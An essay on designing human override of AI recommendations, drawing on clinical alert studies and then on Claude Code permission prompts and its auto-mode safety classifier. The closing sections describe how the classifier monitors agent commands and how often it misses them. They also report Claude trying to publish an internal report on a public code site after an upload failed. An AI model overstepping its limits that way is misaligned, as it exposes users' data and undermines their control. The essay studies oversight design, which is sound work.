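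Some of the clinicians had to justify, in the patient's record, any antibiotic prescription that went against the guidelines. The review *How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours* describes how this worked in an earlier pilot. The alert summarised the guideline and warned that other clinicians would be able to read the reason. If the doctor prescribed the antibiotic without giving a reason, the record would contain the line "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". If she cancelled the prescription, she didn't have to write anything.

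*Interventions Cut Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (Balbi) reports that inappropriate prescribing fell from 23% to 5% over 18 months among clinicians who had to give reasons. But it also fell in the control group, whose members had received training and knew researchers were monitoring them. Another review, *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, estimates the effect of the requirement at 7.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 9.1. So about 11 points of the 18-point drop would probably have happened without the requirement. An earlier, smaller pilot found no significant effect.

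Clinicians seem to have cared what their colleagues would think, and that, rather than the typing, may have changed their minds. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, the trial's protocol, describes two other measures. One was an e-mail comparing each clinician's prescribing with that of the best performers. It added no effort to any prescription, but it reduced inappropriate prescribing by 5.2 percentage points. The other listed alternative treatments on the order screen, which made it easier to choose something else, but it had no significant effect. We can't tell from the trial how much the effort of typing mattered, because no version asked for a reason that stayed private.

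The trial also counted only prescriptions that the guidelines advised against, so a doctor who gave in to the alert was by definition making a better decision. But a dosing system is sometimes wrong, and requiring a reason for every override would discourage the overrides that correct its errors as well as the needless ones.

*GreenZ* (Solanki, 2026), a design framework, recommends a one-click override for an AI system that suggests how urgently a clinic should see each patient. The suggestion and its reasons appear in the intake form that the coordinator uses. The software logs each override without asking why, because Solanki expects that asking would discourage people from disagreeing. If coordinators override more than 30% of suggestions after a 90-day pilot, the clinic reviews whether to keep the feature. Nobody has tested this proposal on coordinators.

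Both designs are based on the assumption that having to give a reason deters people. Whether that is good depends on how often people are right when they disagree with the system. Solanki's choice seems safer for a new system whose accuracy nobody knows. But a silent log records only how often coordinators disagreed. An override rate of 30% could mean that the suggestions were poor or that hurried coordinators rejected good ones. An easy override also does little for someone who accepts everything, since accepting is just as easy.

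Asking for an optional reason might recover some of the missing information. Morton, Santillo and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting the implementation of clinical decision support systems in primary care*, interviewed 23 British clinicians about a system that recommends asthma treatment. Seven of them had used it with patients. Some wanted to record why they had disagreed with it, but a nurse with about 20 years' experience saw no need to explain why she had gone against one recommendation. If notes are voluntary, a hospital might therefore learn least from experienced clinicians, who are best able to spot the system's errors.

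Designers could also add a confirmation step. *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) reports that one raised acceptance of AI diagnoses by 23%, but all the psychologists in its 480,000 runs were simulated. Its algorithm also turns an override into an acceptance whenever the simulated psychologist only weakly prefers to override, so some increase in acceptance is built in.

### Making people think before they accept

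Designers can also slow down acceptance. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of doing this with 199 online workers. The workers looked at a photograph of a meal, and had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested what to swap and estimated how much each replacement would reduce the carbohydrates. It misidentified the main ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

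In two ordinary designs, the suggestion and explanation appeared immediately, and one of these also showed a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. In the other three, people had to choose before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to reveal it. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Designs that force thought |
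|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing people to think first reduced overreliance, but they still did much worse than people without AI on meals where the AI was wrong. It also made no difference to accuracy across all meals. Judging by the averages, people who had to think first were about five points less accurate when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain. These designs are therefore attractive mainly where accepting a wrong recommendation does more harm than rejecting a right one.

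The button put both the advice and its explanation one click away, and the results of the three designs didn't differ significantly, which complicates the case for placing explanations beside the controls. Requiring a click to see the advice itself can be useful, because it gives a doctor a chance to form her own view before she sees the recommended dose. Hiding only the explanation leaves her with a dose and nothing to check it against.

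People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefits were also uneven. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy mental effort got the complete swap right 11% of the time instead of 2%, but the improvement among the others was not significant.

Each participant answered only 26 questions, including practice, in about 15 minutes. A doctor who saw 60 recommendations a day and had to wait 30 seconds for each would lose half an hour daily. After a week she might read her messages during the wait, and the delay would no longer make her think.

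### Correcting the reason instead of the answer

An ordinary override changes the answer but doesn't correct the faulty reason behind it. If a dosing system's recommendation is based on the wrong assumption that a patient is not on dialysis, the doctor can enter a better dose today, but she will get another wrong recommendation tomorrow. Correcting the assumption would take about as much effort as one override and could prevent the need for many later ones.

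In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015), Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues describe a program they built that let people change its predictions by editing its explanations. It sorted messages into folders about hockey and baseball, and displayed the words it used to tell them apart. A bar showed how strongly each word counted towards each sport. Users could add or remove words and drag the bars up or down, and the predictions changed immediately. An undo button reversed any change.

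Forty people used this version for 30 minutes. Another 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could correct the program only by moving messages to the right folder. The researchers measured the program's accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the program puts messages in a folder where they don't belong or leaves out ones that do.

| | Could correct the words | Could only label messages |
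|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| F1 with a short list of words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 with every word in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |

People who could correct the words also scored 52% higher on a test of how the program made its predictions. But when the researchers let the program learn from every word, people who had only labelled many messages ended up with the better classifier (last row). Correcting reasons is therefore most useful when examples are scarce, as they are for a doctor who has only a few days of examples from one patient.

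Kulesza and colleagues wanted the explanation to double as the control, so that people wouldn't have to carry what they had learned from one part of the screen to another. This goes further than placing a rationale next to the button. But participants edited the program's general list of words and couldn't edit the explanation of an individual message. The study also measured how much the program improved, not whether people rejected its wrong predictions.

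Unlike a single override, a correction also risks carrying a mistake into later decisions. If a doctor wrongly marks a patient as being on dialysis, every later dose will be wrong too. The screen would need to keep the correction visible to the next doctor, with a way to undo it.

### What years of alerts do

Hospitals have shown doctors computer warnings for decades, so they have the longest record of how people respond to repeated warnings. Sittig and colleagues cite studies from before 2006 in which clinicians overrode or ignored 54–91% of the computer's suggestions. They say that in nearly all cases in those studies, the alert was correct and most observers would have called ignoring it bad practice. Some overrides are right, for instance when a patient has already taken the drug without trouble.

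This tendency to stop responding to frequent warnings is called *alert fatigue*. Less intrusive warnings don't necessarily prevent it. Cha, Jung and colleagues (*Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, 2020) studied a hospital in Seoul where warnings appear under the prescription while the doctor is typing it. Doctors can read a warning without clicking and override it by carrying on with the prescription. Over 18 months, 993 doctors received 2.7 million warnings and overrode 61.9% of them. The override rate began to climb more steeply after about a year. It averaged 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve, and rose most among doctors who received the most warnings.

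Putting a warning beside the order was therefore not enough to keep doctors responding to it. The study doesn't show that their decisions got worse, because Cha and colleagues didn't check which overrides were appropriate. The doctors may have learned which warnings they could safely ignore.

Some evidence supports this kinder interpretation. *A systematic review of clinicians' acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) grouped 67 hospital studies by how long the system had been in use. The problems included alert fatigue, and after five years clinicians had developed workarounds. But they had also become more discerning. They rarely questioned the data behind the recommendations until a system had been in use for six months, and studies from the second to fifth years often found that they rejected advice that conflicted with their own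 judgement. Few of the studies followed one system over time, so some of these differences may be due to the systems and hospitals studied.

Experience may also change what people want from an explanation. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed 14 Australian intensive-care doctors and nurses, who valued explanations most for complex cases, for junior staff and when a tool was new. Half wanted explanations to be short and optional. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter less once people have learned from results how far to trust a tool. However, none of the interviewees had used an AI-driven decision tool, so they were describing what they expected to want.

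An experienced doctor may still need a rationale beside the button when it includes new facts about the patient. On her thousandth dose of vancomycin, she may not need to read again that weak kidneys clear the drug slowly, but she could use a line showing that this patient's creatinine has nearly doubled since yesterday.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

Programmers who use AI agents can face more accept-or-override decisions in a day than a doctor does. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of these prompts and suggested that many were clicking through without reading. Anthropic was justifying its decision to replace most of the prompts with an automated classifier.

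The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers weren't paying attention. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would refuse those 30 and approve the other 97%. Someone who refused 30 requests at random would also approve 97%, but would stop only about one of the dangerous ones.

Anthropic also commissioned a test that could distinguish between two such people. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Nothing harmful would run if they approved it. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. Testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

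| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

These counts, derived from Anthropic's totals, suggest that adding a human reviewer to the classifier would have stopped only six more commands out of 1,053.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files are at stake. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The most striking result is that about five in six testers missed the command even early on, and fatigue can explain only a small part of that.

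Real users also avoid the prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a standing rule to allow shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Prompts that appear too often may therefore provide no protection.

People rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. This shows that the same users do push back on some things, but it isn't evidence that they catch more danger in plans. A programmer may reject a safe plan because she prefers another design, and a plan is easy to change before work has started.

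### Fewer and better questions

Showing fewer prompts would take less of people's attention and make each remaining prompt more worth reading. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. If software approves the clearly safe ones and asks about 50, including nine of the dangerous ones, the share of prompts that are dangerous rises from 1% to 18%. The access-cost model predicts that people would then read the prompts more carefully.

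Showing fewer prompts would achieve almost nothing unless the remaining ones also made the danger easier to see. A user who caught 13.6% of the dangerous requests among all 1,000 would stop 1.4 of them on average. If she saw only the remaining prompts and caught 17% of the nine dangerous requests among them, like a tester early in a session, she would stop 1.5. The prompt that displayed the consequence above the buttons seems to have made the danger easier to see.

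Anthropic instead lets the classifier decide. It blocks risky commands and leaves Claude to find a safer way, and it returns control to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's own explanations, because a persuasive one might lead it to approve something dangerous. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse when it also received those explanations and the results of earlier commands. Anthropic apparently worries that a rationale could mislead a machine reviewer much as written reasons misled lay people judging moles.

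The classifier also makes mistakes. In the earlier tests, it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Usually it had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic says that someone who already reviews every action carefully might be worse off with the classifier. In August, the company still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

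This is close to Solanki's rule of reserving confirmations for actions that are irreversible or have a large impact, but it can be hard to tell which actions those are. Uploading a file looks routine, but it can be harmful depending on where the file goes and who can read it there. A rule based on the type of command would either prompt for every upload or let the harmful ones through.

Reviewing a plan instead of each step lets the user decide while she is thinking about what she wants, and it replaces dozens of interruptions with one. But an agent can carry out a sensible plan badly, as it did with the aquarium prices, or later do something that was never in the plan. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the classifier blocked the attempt. No plan would have included that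 step, because Claude chose it only after the upload failed. A prompt that appeared only when the agent departed from its approved plan could have shown the user both destinations side by side.
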